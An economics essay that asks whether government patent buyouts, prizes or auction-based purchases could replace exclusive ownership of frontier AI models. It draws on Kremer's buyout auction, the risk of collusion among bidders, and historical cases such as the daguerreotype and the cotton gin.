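# Could public buyouts or prizes replace exclusive ownership of frontier AI advances?

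## Exclusive ownership and the ways to pay for an advance without it

In a patent buyout, a government or foundation buys a patent, usually to let everyone use the invention. A prize is a payment for a result that meets stated conditions, whether or not the winner keeps exclusive rights. Economists and politicians were already debating such rewards as alternatives to monopolies for inventors in the nineteenth century, and governments have sometimes tried them. *Patent Buyouts* (Kremer, 1998) describes how the French government bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in 1839 and put the process in the public domain.

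Could a government do the same with a frontier AI advance, meaning a new model, or a method for building one, that puts its owner ahead of the best rivals? Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own such advances exclusively, in that they can keep others from using them, mainly through secrecy. No government has yet bought a frontier model to release it, so the evidence comes from other industries and economic models, and some of the argument is inference.

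### Why ideas are hard to pay for

A surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, but any number of people can use the Pythagorean theorem at once. Economists call this property of ideas nonrivalry. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a survey of the work for which Romer shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explains why it upsets the ordinary price system. Output is Y = F(A, X), where A is the stock of ideas and X is all other inputs, such as machines, materials and working hours. Doubling X doubles Y, because a second factory can use the same design as the first. But when output rises in proportion to X, a competitive market that pays each unit of X the value of what it adds at the margin pays out all of Y, leaving nothing for whoever produced A. Romer's answer was imperfect competition, in which the owner of an idea charges more than the cost of supply and the profit pays for the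 search for new ideas.

AI models have much the same cost structure. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, describe the supplier of a frontier model as a firm that pays a training cost F once and then serves each unit of usage at a constant cost c. If the firm charges a price p and expects a total discounted usage of U over the model's life, it trains the model only when

(p − c) × U ≥ F.

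If competition pushes p down to c, the left side is zero and the firm recovers none of its training cost, F. That cost is large. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that training a frontier model then cost about $100 million and that models already in development would cost about $1 billion.

Unlike a theorem, a model also has a non-negligible cost c. Copying its file costs almost nothing, but every answer it produces uses chips and electricity.

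### What exclusivity costs

Suppose a laboratory builds a model that checks engineering drawings and sells access for a single fee. At a price of P dollars, (100 − P) thousand customers buy, and each costs $20 to serve. The laboratory's profit before development costs, in thousands of dollars, is (P − 20)(100 − P), which is highest at P = 60. The table compares that price with a price equal to the cost of serving a customer. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

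| | Monopoly price | Price at cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $60 | $20 |
| Customers | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Profit before development cost | $1.6 million | $0 |
| Consumer surplus | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |
| Total benefit | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |

The missing $0.8 million is the deadweight loss. It falls on 40,000 people who value the service at more than the $20 it costs to serve them but less than the $60 the laboratory charges, and who therefore go without.

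The case for exclusivity rests on the cost of development. If the model cost $1.2 million to build, the monopoly price would cover that, but the price at cost would not. If it cost $2 million, the laboratory would not build it even with exclusivity, although the model would be worth more than that to society at either price. Exclusivity can therefore keep some people from using the advances it pays for and still fail to pay for others that are worth having.

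A buyout is meant to address both problems. If a government paid the laboratory $1.6 million and released the model, the laboratory would be no worse off. Customers would gain $2.4 million, provided that enough firms could run the model for competition to bring its price down to $20. The government would have to raise the money through taxes, which also do damage. Kremer replies that a monopoly is itself a tax, and a badly designed one, because it puts the whole burden on a single product. In the example, the markup over cost works like a 200 percent tax on using the model. Kremer puts the equivalent tax at several thousand percent for some patented drugs.

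Kremer estimates how far the social value of an advance (what it is worth to everyone, including its owner) exceeds its private value (what it earns the owner). The estimate starts from studies in which the social rate of return on research is at least twice the private rate. One of them examined seventeen innovations and found average returns of 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the firm. Pricing at cost would add back the deadweight loss, which Kremer estimates for drugs at a quarter of profits and consumer surplus combined, and this raises the ratio from 2 to 2.5. Kremer then supposes that a quarter of research money goes on duplicating existing products, which makes the return to original work a third higher again, at about 3.33 times the private return. Most of the analysis uses the cautious figure of 2, the same ratio as in the example above ($3.2 million to $1.6 million).

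These numbers are rough because the drug estimate assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, an assumption Kremer calls crude, and the duplication share is a guess. They also may not apply well to AI. Several laboratories sell models that are close substitutes, which should hold prices below the monopoly level and shrink the deadweight loss. Each laboratory also pays for its own training runs, many of them to reach results a rival already has, so duplication may be the larger waste.

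Exclusive ownership also hinders follow-on innovation, the later inventions that build on an earlier one. James Watt's patent covered all steam engines and blocked development of the high-pressure engine. A developer who needs an owner's permission but must spend money before knowing the terms may not begin.

### The instruments

Seven arrangements come up repeatedly in this field.

- A patent is a legal right, for a limited term, to stop others from making or using an invention. In return the inventor publishes how it works.
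- A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while it stays secret. A rival who discovers the same thing independently is free to use it.
- A research grant pays for work before anyone knows the result.
- A prize pays only for a result that meets the stated conditions. The sponsor may or may not require the winner to give up exclusive rights.
- A patent buyout pays for an invention that already exists, and the buyer then usually opens it to everyone.
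- An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to subsidise purchases of it, if it meets a specification. The usual example, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also gives, is a guaranteed minimum price for vaccines for the developing world.
- A compulsory licence is a government order that lets others use a protected invention without the owner's consent, normally for a fee.

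Grants, prizes and buyouts differ most in what the government has to know, and when. Kremer accepts that subsidising research directly would be best if officials knew the costs and benefits of every project in advance and could bind themselves to their promises. But officials do not know these costs and benefits, and a grant-holder may work slackly or drift towards questions of purely scientific interest. Several studies that Kremer cites find lower returns on publicly financed research than on private research, though he notes that others disagree. A prize gives a stronger incentive to succeed, but the sponsor has to be able to describe the result before it exists. A buyout avoids this problem because the government can inspect the finished invention. However, if the government sets the price after the inventor has spent the money, it can set it too low, which would discourage later inventors.

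These approaches also differ in how they affect exclusivity. A compulsory licence overrides it, and a buyout followed by release ends it. A grant, a prize or an advance market commitment determines how the inventor is paid, but not who may use the result, unless the contract specifies that too.

### What a laboratory owns

The French government bought the daguerreotype, a process a person could learn from a manual. A leading AI laboratory holds at least six kinds of asset, and a buyer could copy only some of them.

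Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are a computer file and the easiest part of an advance to copy. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The economics chapter *Growth and Ideas* distinguishes an idea from the copies of its blueprint, which can cost something to make, but copying weights costs very little compared with training the model. Once the public has downloaded the weights, no one can recall them.

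Training methods can be copied to the extent that someone has written them down, as code, settings or records of failed experiments. They do not come with the weights. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that developers who release weights often withhold the fine-tuning and tool integration that make a model useful in practice. A purchase contract would have to name these separately.

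Data can also be copied, though its value varies. Initial training draws mostly on text publicly available on the internet, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* treats the advantage that laboratories claim from it as largely illusory. Material for the later stages of training, including human ratings of answers and records of what users ask, is more often private. Only a company that still has users can keep collecting this material, so a purchased copy would start to become outdated on the day of the sale.

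The staff's knowledge is harder to transfer. Engineers can document a method and train others in it, but much of their skill lies in judging which experiment to run next. Their time is also rival, like the surgeon's. A government can hire engineers who are willing to come, but they may leave afterwards.

Computing capacity cannot be copied. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs, and divides it among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. A chip assigned to one of these uses is not available for the others. Much of this capacity does not belong to the laboratory. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead,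 and that its commitments include $161 billion in five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. It also reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. A government could take over such leases, but doing so would take the machines away from another user.

Obtaining a model's weights does not give a company customers either. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a government released Anthropic's weights, those three companies would be well placed to run the model themselves and sell it to their existing customers.

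Tan and colleagues conclude that released models are "impure public goods", free to copy but useful only with other things that are not free. They compare such models to an openly licensed library so large that readers need a paid guide to find a book. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) also says that anyone who deploys a model needs compute, suitable data and infrastructure, though openness makes the model cheaper to evaluate and adapt. In the worked example, release would therefore bring the price down to $20 only if many firms had the machines to run the model.

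### Buying the advance and buying the company

Public shareholdings are a different kind of transaction. In 2026, for example, OpenAI proposed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to CTV News. A share gives its holder a claim on a company's profits, with or without a vote, but no right to use or publish what the company has made.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its first public sale of shares, shows how little control a shareholder may get. The company offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A buyer of the whole offering would pay roughly $58 billion to $64 billion and get neither a voting majority nor a copy of the weights. A single special share, held by a company that the seven founders own, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial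 stake elects a majority of the board.

A shareholding also gives the state a reason to want exclusivity to last. If the state owned 5 percent of the laboratory in the example, it would have a claim to $80,000 of the $1.6 million profit, which it would lose if the model became free to all. As long as the model stayed exclusive, the 40,000 excluded customers would still go without it. If the state instead bought the entire company, it would hold the exclusive rights itself and could either release the advance or keep it in public custody, closed or licensed under conditions.

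### Two claims about public purchase

Cheaper access is the traditional argument for a buyout. For frontier AI there are two further hopes, and they need separate tests.

One is that public purchase would weaken the race between laboratories. Gan models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe, so each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on research effort, they would take 69 months. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all of them slow to that coordinated pace. A government buyout might not have the same effect, because Gan's laboratories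 publish without being paid, whereas a buyout pays whoever has the advance to sell. If it pays the first to arrive, laboratories still have a reason to race.

The other hope is that public purchase would spread control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that only a few companies can afford to train the most expensive models, and expects those few to dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI is developed and used. Open weights would let others run and modify a model without its maker's permission, but they would still need machines to run it and to train its successor. If a government kept the model it bought in public custody, control of the technology might become more concentrated than before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a related arrangement in which the United States, its allies and private developers would jointly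 run a frontier project. It argues that the project's clear lead would reduce the incentive to race, but concedes that the number of frontier projects might fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

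## How an auction can set the price of a patent buyout

A government that wants to buy an invention has to set a price, but its officials usually know less than the owner about what the invention will earn. Robert Guell and Marvin Fischbaum proposed in 1995 that the United States take drug patents by eminent domain, the power to acquire private property for public use, and let judges decide the compensation. Kremer objected that anyone with such freedom could underpay inventors, and that companies would waste resources trying to influence the decision. In his alternative, other firms value the patent by bidding for it, and the government pays that value multiplied by a fixed markup.

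### The steps of the auction

1. The owner of a patent applies to sell it and agrees to pay the administrative costs.
2. Other firms submit sealed bids.
3. The government estimates the patent's private value from the bids, multiplies it by the markup and makes the owner an offer.
4. The owner accepts or refuses. An owner who refuses keeps the patent, with the same rights as before.
5. If the owner accepts, the government pays and then draws lots. Most of the time it puts the patent in the public domain.
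6. In a few cases, which the draw decides, it sells the patent to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose the three highest bids for a drug patent are $100 million, $90 million and $80 million. Kremer suggests basing the price on the third-highest, so that one reckless bidder cannot move it. If the top bid in past auctions was typically 1.25 times the third, and was a fair guide to private value, the government estimates that value at 1.25 × $80 million = $100 million. With a markup of 2, it offers the owner $200 million, whether or not it then sells the patent to a bidder. If it sells one patent in ten, it has a 10 percent chance of getting back the second-highest bid of $90 million, so the purchase costs it $191 million on average.

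The occasional sales give firms a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth. If the government released every patent it bought, firms could bid any amount without ever having to pay. The second-price rule helps too, because a firm's bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. A firm that values the patent at $90 million and bids $110 million may have to buy it for $100 million. If it bids $70 million, it may lose a patent it could have had for $80 million. A one-in-ten chance of a sale reduces the expected gain or loss from every bid by the same proportion, so the best bid stays the same.

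The lottery does reduce the reward for studying the patent. If an investigation costs $2 million and a firm expects to gain $10 million by winning, the work pays in an ordinary auction. If only one patent in ten is actually sold, the expected gain drops to $1 million and the firm may stay away. Kremer accepts that such costs would reduce the number of bidders, but expects them to be small compared with the value of an approved drug. In *Perfecting Patent Prizes* (2003), a review of several such schemes, the legal scholar Abramowicz is less confident and thinks some auctions would attract very few bidders.

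Releasing the patent lowers the price only if other firms can make the product at a similar cost. Suppose the product costs the inventor $20 a unit to make and, given demand, the monopoly price is twice that, or $40. If a rival can supply the product at $25, release brings the price down to about $25. If the cheapest rival needs $45, the inventor keeps charging $40 after the release and also has the buyout payment. Kremer concedes that a buyout would not reduce monopoly pricing in the second case.

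### Where the markup comes from

Ideally the government would pay an invention's full social value, because firms would then invest only when the expected benefit to society exceeded the cost. The auction reveals only private value. Kremer's estimates of the ratio between them run from 2 to 3.33. The upper figure multiplies the ratio of social to private returns by his adjustments for deadweight loss and duplicated research:

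2 × 5/4 × 4/3 ≈ 3.33.

Using a ratio of returns as a ratio of values assumes that social and private benefits arrive on a similar timetable. Social returns also vary widely. One study that Kremer cites estimated a 270 percent social return for the CT scanner industry, while a survey of many studies found an average close to 50 percent. A single markup for all patents would therefore overpay for some and underpay for others.

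The factor of 5/4 for deadweight loss depends on the shape of demand. Lichtman (1997) points out in *Pricing Prozac* that with a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per unit, consumer surplus and deadweight loss each equal half the monopolist's profit. Deadweight loss is then a third of profit and consumer surplus combined, instead of Kremer's quarter, and the product is worth exactly twice its profit, excluding benefits to other researchers. The model that checks engineering drawings is an example of this.

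The last factor, 4/3, is based on the assumption that duplicates have no value to society. The evidence for the factor is a sample of patented innovations, 60 percent of which competitors imitated within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost. But an imitation can have some value, for instance to patients who cannot take the original drug. Kremer also cites research on drug companies in which competitors' work helped a firm's own research, which suggests that the factor may count too much of that work as waste.

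Kremer concludes that regular buyouts would raise the best markup above the range of 2 to 3.33. They would encourage more research, so each invention would face competition sooner and earn less over its life, which would lower its private value relative to its social value.

The markup also changes the owner's behaviour before the sale. A company that expects to keep its patent stops spending on development and marketing when another dollar would add less than a dollar to the patent's private value. If it expects to sell at a markup of 2, it keeps spending until another dollar would add less than 50 cents.

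In reply to an early version of the proposal, Lichtman argued that the damage from raising the necessary taxes would weigh heavily against the gain. Lichtman's alternative leaves the patent in place and gives coupons to people who value a drug above its production cost but below its price. Someone willing to pay $4 for a $5 drug needs only a $1 coupon. According to Abramowicz, a perfectly targeted scheme would cost one-eighth as much as a buyout under Lichtman's simplifying assumptions. But the government would need to know what each patient was willing to pay. Kremer replies that a patent owner who knew this could already charge each customer a different price, and that coupons would not bring the reward for research closer to the research's social value.

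### When the owner knows more than the bidders

A second use of the markup is to persuade well-informed owners to sell. Suppose a patent is equally likely to be worth any amount between $10 billion and $90 billion to whoever holds it. The owner knows the figure, but the bidders know only the range. A bidder might start at the average, $50 billion. Without a markup, only owners whose patents are worth less than that would accept, and those patents are worth $30 billion on average. If bidders drop to $30 billion, the owners still willing to sell hold patents worth $20 billion on average. The bids keep falling until they reach $10 billion, and no one sells. Economists call the underlying problem the winner's curse, because winning is a sign of having bid too much.

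With a markup M, an owner accepts a bid of B if the patent is worth less than M × B. The patents that change hands are then worth between $10 billion and M × B, and bidders offer the average of those two figures:

B = (10 + M × B) / 2, which gives B = 10 / (2 − M).

Bids rise with M in this way until M × B reaches $90 billion. At that point every owner sells, so bidders can safely offer the full average of $50 billion.

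| Markup | Bid | Government's offer | Share of patents sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion | none |
| 1.5 | $20 billion | $30 billion | 25 percent |
| 1.7 | $33 billion | $57 billion | 58 percent |
| 1.8 | $50 billion | $90 billion | all |
| 2 | $50 billion | $100 billion | all |

A small increase in the markup, from 1.5 to 1.8, raises the share of patents sold from a quarter to all of them and triples the government's offer.

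Kremer points out that the result depends on every value in the range being equally likely. Suppose instead that nine patents in ten are worth $10 billion and the tenth is worth $410 billion. The average is still $50 billion, but with a markup of 2, a bid of $50 billion produces an offer of only $100 billion, which the owner of the valuable patent would refuse. Bidders realise this and bid $10 billion, so the government buys the ordinary patents for $20 billion each and fails to buy the valuable one. To buy that one too, it would need a markup of 8.2, which would turn a $50 billion bid into a $410 billion offer.

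Kremer answers that drug values may vary widely in hindsight even if bidders knew almost as much as the owner beforehand. Lottery tickets also turn out to have very unequal values, but their sellers don't know in advance which ones will win. By the time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, bidders know how well it works, what side effects it has and how many people have the disease. Small biotechnology firms already sell patents to larger companies without any markup, though differences in information sometimes block those deals.

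### Substitutes and complements

Bids for one patent can depend on what happens to another. Prozac and Zoloft are competing antidepressants, so a firm bidding for the Prozac patent has to consider that Zoloft may soon be free for anyone to make. This can sharply reduce bids if the government releases nine patents in ten and draws lots for each separately. Abramowicz takes the extreme case of two drugs that are perfect substitutes and cost nothing to produce. The Prozac patent is then worth something to its buyer only if the Zoloft patent also stays in private hands, which happens one time in ten, so bidders offer at most a tenth of what they would pay if Zoloft did not exist.

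Kremer's remedy is joint randomisation. The holder of an older patent can ask the government to auction it again alongside a new rival's patent. The government then uses one random draw to decide whether to release both patents to the public or sell each to its highest bidder. A firm bidding for Prozac's patent therefore knows that if it gets the patent, Zoloft will be under patent too, and can bid accordingly. Officials do not have to decide which drugs are substitutes, because a joint draw for two unrelated patents does no harm.

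The government must pay the markup on a patent only once, even if the patent goes through the auction again. Abramowicz gives the example of an invention that would yield $1 million in monopoly profits. If its buyer could resell it to the government at a markup of 2, bids would start at around $2 million, and higher still if buyers expected further rounds. One of Kremer's footnotes already rules out a second markup for patents in a joint draw, though Abramowicz presents the problem as a flaw that Kremer missed.

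Two difficulties remain. The legal scholar Rai, quoted by Abramowicz, observes that so many drugs have close imitations that buyouts would in effect become mandatory for many original patents. An owner who refused to sell would compete with a free substitute. Joint randomisation also works best for things people use up quickly, because it does not stop buyers of a durable product from putting off a purchase if they expect a rival product to become free next year.

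The government risks overpaying for complements, products that are worth more together. For example, two inventions might earn $0.1 billion each alone but $1 billion together, with social value always twice private value. Once one is free, the other adds $0.9 billion. Bidders for each invention expect the government to release the other, so they bid almost $0.9 billion for each. At a markup of 2, the government pays almost $1.8 billion for each, or almost $3.6 billion for a pair whose social value is $2 billion. Inventors would also have a reason to split one invention into several patents.

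Kremer would have the government buy complementary patents only as a set, which in this example would cost $2 billion. If a single owner held the patents and refused the joint offer, the government would bid for just one of them, chosen at random. For two inventions that are worthless apart, the owner prefers to sell the set whenever the markup exceeds 2 − p, where p is the chance that the government passes a patent to the high bidder, so a markup of 2 is always enough. If different owners held the patents and could not agree, the government would make an offer to only one of them, chosen at random with better odds for owners of more valuable patents.

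Owners of complementary patents, unlike owners of substitutes, have no reason to tell officials that their patents are connected, because they earn more by selling them separately. Kremer suggests inviting bids on each patent and on the set, and treating the patents as complements if the bid for the set exceeds the total for the separate patents. As Abramowicz notes, officials would have to suspect a connection before asking for such bids, and the test fails if the inventor brings the patents to auction years apart.

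### Collusion

Collusion is perhaps the scheme's chief weakness, by Kremer's own account. In an example from Abramowicz, a company with a worthless patent promises another firm $200,000 to bid $1 million for it. If the government sells one patent in ten, the purchase costs the second firm an average of $100,000, leaving it an average profit of $100,000. If that bid sets the price, the patent's owner collects $1 million before the markup.

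The lottery makes this possible because the owner is always paid, while the bidder pays only when the patent is sold to them. If M is the markup and p is the chance of sale, each extra dollar on the bid that sets the price brings the owner M dollars and costs the bidder at most p dollars on average. With a markup of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of sale, their joint gain is at least $1.90 per extra dollar. Selling more patents reduces this gain but cannot eliminate it, since p is never more than 1 and M is at least 2. The government therefore has to police the auction, and Kremer lists several ways to do so.

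The simplest safeguard against bribed bids is to base the offer on the third-highest bid, so that an owner has to bribe three firms to raise it. Abramowicz replies that the second and third firms would accept small bribes because they would know they would never have to buy the patent. If only three firms bid, the third-highest bid is also the lowest.

The government could also hold a bidder to its offer if it suspects the patent's owner of bribing the bidder. Suppose the government's best estimate of the patent's value is $100 million and the bidder offers $150 million. The government could buy the patent for one dollar more than its estimate and make the bidder buy it for $150 million, for a profit of almost $50 million. This works only if officials can tell a bribed bid from an optimistic one. Abramowicz expects that owners accused of bribery would be entitled to a hearing, and notes that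 every mistaken accusation would leave a patent in private hands.

Other precautions include rewards for whistle-blowers, deposits from bidders, disclosure of financial ties, and lists of firms that regularly lose money on the patents they buy. Inventors could not buy their patents back, because a company known for doing so at generous prices would attract inflated bids. However, if the inventor is the cheapest producer and the draw sends the patent to someone else, this ban results in a monopoly with higher production costs.

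Kremer would also consider capping the price. The government could wait several years before buying and limit the payment to a multiple of the drug's annual revenue. Or it could base the cap on sales after the buyout, multiplied by an official estimate of each dose's value to society. In a more elaborate version, the owner is paid only if the draw sends the patent to the high bidder. The payment is then the lower of the bid and the drug's actual profit, multiplied by the markup and divided by the probability of sale. With a markup of 2 and a one-in-ten chance of sale, the owner would receive twenty times the lower figure in one case out of ten and nothing otherwise. Kremer thinks inventors could insure against the draw because the odds are known. But they could still inflate the cap by creating artificial sales, and any cap that relies on an official estimate brings back some of the discretion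 the auction was meant to avoid.

None of these measures deals well with firms that collude without ever making an agreement. Two drug companies that meet repeatedly in auctions could each bid generously for the other's patents and expect the same in return. Abramowicz thinks the government would struggle to prove collusion if the bids were high but not absurd.

Noussair and Seres (2017), in *The Effect of Collusion on Efficiency in Experimental Auctions*, ran second-price sealed-bid auctions in a laboratory and let participants form a cartel, talk to one another and make side payments. A large majority joined the cartel. This supports the worry that a patent owner could pay bidders to push the price up, but it doesn't show how often that fraud would occur, because the cartels in the experiment were made up of buyers, who gain by keeping prices down.

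Kremer replies that an inflated payment mainly transfers money, and does less harm than leaving inventors with under half the social value of their work. If collusion raised auction prices by half and the right markup was 3 times the price, the government could offer 2 times instead. He also points out that peer review of research grants is highly vulnerable to collusion, yet works reasonably well. But taxpayers fund the excess, and a lower markup for everyone would penalise honest sellers.

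### Where the auction would work

Kremer recommends starting with drugs. A private foundation could run a first trial, and if it went well, the government might set aside about $100 million for more trials. He chose drugs because they meet several conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

The first condition is that patents protect the invention effectively. AI laboratories protect their advances mainly through secrecy, so there may be no patent to auction. The scheme also needs many potential bidders who could make the product. Kremer's example is oral albuterol sulfate, an asthma drug that fourteen firms produced. Few companies could afford to bid for a frontier model, and they would include the seller's direct rivals. Joint bidding would reduce the number of separate bids further. Asker, Baccara and Lee find that limiting the size of bidding coalitions in patent auctions benefits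 the seller. Competition could also be weak after release, because open models rely on a small number of hosting providers, according to Tan and colleagues.

Drugs also sell far above their cost, so a buyout can remove a large price distortion. Competition between similar models probably makes the distortion smaller in AI, and free models add to the pressure on prices. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an opinion piece, puts free models only a few months behind those of the leading laboratories, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that open-weight models have been closing the performance gap. But drugs suit a buyout partly because companies spend so much on imitations, and AI fits that condition well because companies duplicate one another's training runs.

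Bidders for a drug patent have the results of the drug's clinical trials, whereas bidders for an AI model could test what it does but would find it harder to judge how long it will stay ahead. Joint randomisation suits medicines because patients use them up, and it also suits AI because customers mostly pay for access as they use it. Most drugs have a single important patent, but a model has many complements. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that the benefits of openness depend on whether the developer shares training data, code and documentation as well as weights. A government that bought these complements one at a time could run into the overpayment described above.

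An approved drug needs little further development, but according to Schneier on Security, a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so a ceiling based on several years of sales would come too late. Administrative costs would be small relative to the value of a frontier advance, as they are for a major drug. Kremer's last reason is fairness. By buying out drug patents, taxpayers would relieve sick people of a cost that falls on them through bad luck, which is not true of patents on yachts. AI lies somewhere in between, because many of its paying customers are businesses.

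Free substitutes are already an issue in AI policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier development. Kremer feared the same effect from releasing one of two competing drugs. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) challenges Ball's claim. Joint randomisation could protect a laboratory against government releases, but not against a competitor that gives its model away.

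Where an auction would attract too few bidders, the stock market may provide a valuation. In *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*, Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2022) infer what a drug is worth from the change in its maker's market value when the FDA approves it. If investors thought approval was 70 percent likely and the company's value rises by $300 million on the news, that rise represents the remaining 30 percent of the drug's value, so the drug is worth $1 billion. They estimate that an approved drug from a smaller firm is worth $2.16 billion on average. To keep share prices from reflecting an expected government payment instead of the drug's earnings, they propose that the government buy only a few drugs, chosen at random. The method does badly for large companies because news about one drug also changes what investors think of the rest of the business. It values the average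 cancer drug from a large firm at $81.6 billion, which the researchers consider implausible. An estimate for a single Google model would have the same problem.

Kremer proposes a fallback for industries with too few bidders or ineffective patents, and frontier AI appears to have both problems. The government would pay the number of units sold after the buyout multiplied by officials' estimate of the average consumer surplus per unit. If the model that checks engineering drawings were released at cost, 80,000 customers would gain an average surplus of $40 each, so the payment would be $3.2 million, the model's full social value. If officials estimated the surplus at $15, the offer would be only $1.2 million, and the laboratory would do better to keep its monopoly profit of $1.6 million.

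*Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virag, 2014) models a buyout that relies less on official judgement. The government bases the payment on sales under the patent and on outcomes in the competitive market after the buyout. Together these often reveal what consumers are willing to pay, and some form of buyout is often still the best policy even when the inventor can manipulate sales. Both approaches need a measure of how much people use the product once it is free. Manufacturers' sales provide one for a drug, but anyone who downloads an AI model's weights can run it on their own machines without anyone else knowing how often they use it.

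## What governments bought in the past and what they did with it

South Carolina in 1802, France in 1839, the US Navy in 1918 and the British government in 1944 all bought inventions without holding an auction. Officials either bargained with the owner or announced what they would pay. South Carolina and France then let people use the inventions. The Navy wanted to keep its purchase away from a foreign company, and Britain wanted a research centre of its own.

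### The daguerreotype

By 1837 the French inventor Louis Daguerre could fix the image from a camera on a metal plate. He offered the instructions to a single buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers at 1,000 francs each, but Kremer reports that he found no buyer. François Arago, who directed the Paris Observatory and sat in the Chamber of Deputies, then persuaded the interior minister that the state should buy the process and give it to the world.

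In *Bill Presented to the Chamber of Deputies, France* (1839), the minister, Duchatel, asked the deputies to approve annual pensions for life of 6,000 francs for Daguerre and 4,000 francs for Isidore Niépce, whose late father had been Daguerre's partner. Their widows would receive half. Daguerre's pension was larger partly because he also agreed to reveal how he produced the Diorama, a popular show of painted scenes under changing light. The sellers had first asked for a lump sum of 200,000 francs, according to Khan's *Inventing Prizes* (2015), though the English translation of the bill has 2,000,000. If both men lived another twenty years, their pensions would total 200,000 francs, but at 5 percent interest those payments would be worth only about 125,000 francs at the start.

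Kremer treats France's purchase of Daguerre's photographic process as a patent buyout. Khan searched nineteenth-century patent records and found that Daguerre never held a French patent for this or any other invention. The minister argued for the purchase on the grounds that no patent could protect the process, because anyone who learned it could use it, and that the secret might otherwise die with its inventors. France therefore bought a trade secret. This weakens Kremer's inference from the case that buyouts may encourage inventors to patent their discoveries instead of hiding them. The case better supports his point that publishing the method helped other researchers, who used it in work on chemical reactivity and the solar spectrum.

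Arago, who lobbied for the sale, also examined the sealed descriptions that Daguerre handed over, tried the process himself and certified that the documents were complete. The minister told the deputies that offers from foreign rulers justified the sum the inventors had first requested. Khan sees the episode as an example of how an inventor with influential friends could negotiate a reward through politics. Earlier inventors whose work had gone into the process received nothing when France gave it away.

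The gift did not extend to England, where a patent agent, Miles Berry, took out a patent on Daguerre's behalf in August 1839. The French government let it stand. Khan considers this a breach of the bargain. In March 1840 Daguerre and Berry asked the British government to buy the English patent and open it to the public, arguing that few people could afford a licence. The government declined the next day.

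Elsewhere the process spread fast. Within months translators had put Daguerre's manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors were soon improving the lenses and the chemistry. Photographers made many millions of daguerreotypes in little more than fifteen years, according to Daniel (2004), in *The Daguerreian Age in France*. Later improvements are harder to count because photographers never patented many of them. *New or Improved?*, a study of early American photography patents, finds no more than six a year between 1840 and 1854, and none in 1844, 1845 or 1848. None of these figures isolates the effect of the release. That would require comparing places where the process was free with places where it was not, such as England, where Daguerre's patent remained in force.

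Kremer also sees a danger in the way the daguerreotype spread. In 1841 the English inventor William Fox Talbot patented a rival process, the calotype, which produced a negative from which a photographer could print many copies. Talbot charged high fees, and the free daguerreotype became the standard. Suppose that, after paying for materials, a photographer could earn 10 shillings from each daguerreotype and 12 from each calotype, but owed Talbot 3 shillings for each calotype. He would choose the daguerreotype even though the calotype was worth more. Lens makers and chemists would then work on the process that most people used, and the better one might fall further behind.

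It is uncertain how much harm this did, and Kremer does not claim to know which process was better at the time. Daguerreotypes were remarkably clear, but each was a single picture. Photographers working on paper could make many prints from one negative and produce larger images more easily. Paper photography began to replace the daguerreotype in the early 1850s, and by 1860 daguerreotypes had almost disappeared from France. The free technique may have delayed this change by some years.

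Talbot's fees also contributed to the problem. If a government had bought both processes and released them, neither would have had a price advantage. Kremer proposes a joint draw for competing drugs to prevent the same imbalance. A government that released one AI laboratory's model but not its competitors' would give developers a similar reason to build on the free one, even if it wasn't the best.

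### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney held a US patent on the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, but earned little from it. Local carpenters and blacksmiths could copy the machine, and when Whitney sued for infringement, Southern juries found technicalities on which to rule against him. In 1802, facing bankruptcy, he sold the rights for South Carolina to the state government for $50,000. Kremer calls this a tiny fraction of the surplus from the invention, which he puts at millions of dollars. (That figure takes no account of the enslaved people who grew much of the cotton.)

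In 1803 the state stopped paying what it still owed. It sued to recover the money Whitney had already received and had him arrested, on what Kremer describes as flimsy pretexts. The legislature reversed the decision in 1804. Kremer concludes that the main political risk is that governments will refuse to pay a fair price once an invention exists, rather than that inventors will bribe officials to buy useless patents. Whitney was exposed to this risk because he had agreed to wait for part of his money and had little left to withhold after the sale. Daguerre took a similar risk by accepting a pension.

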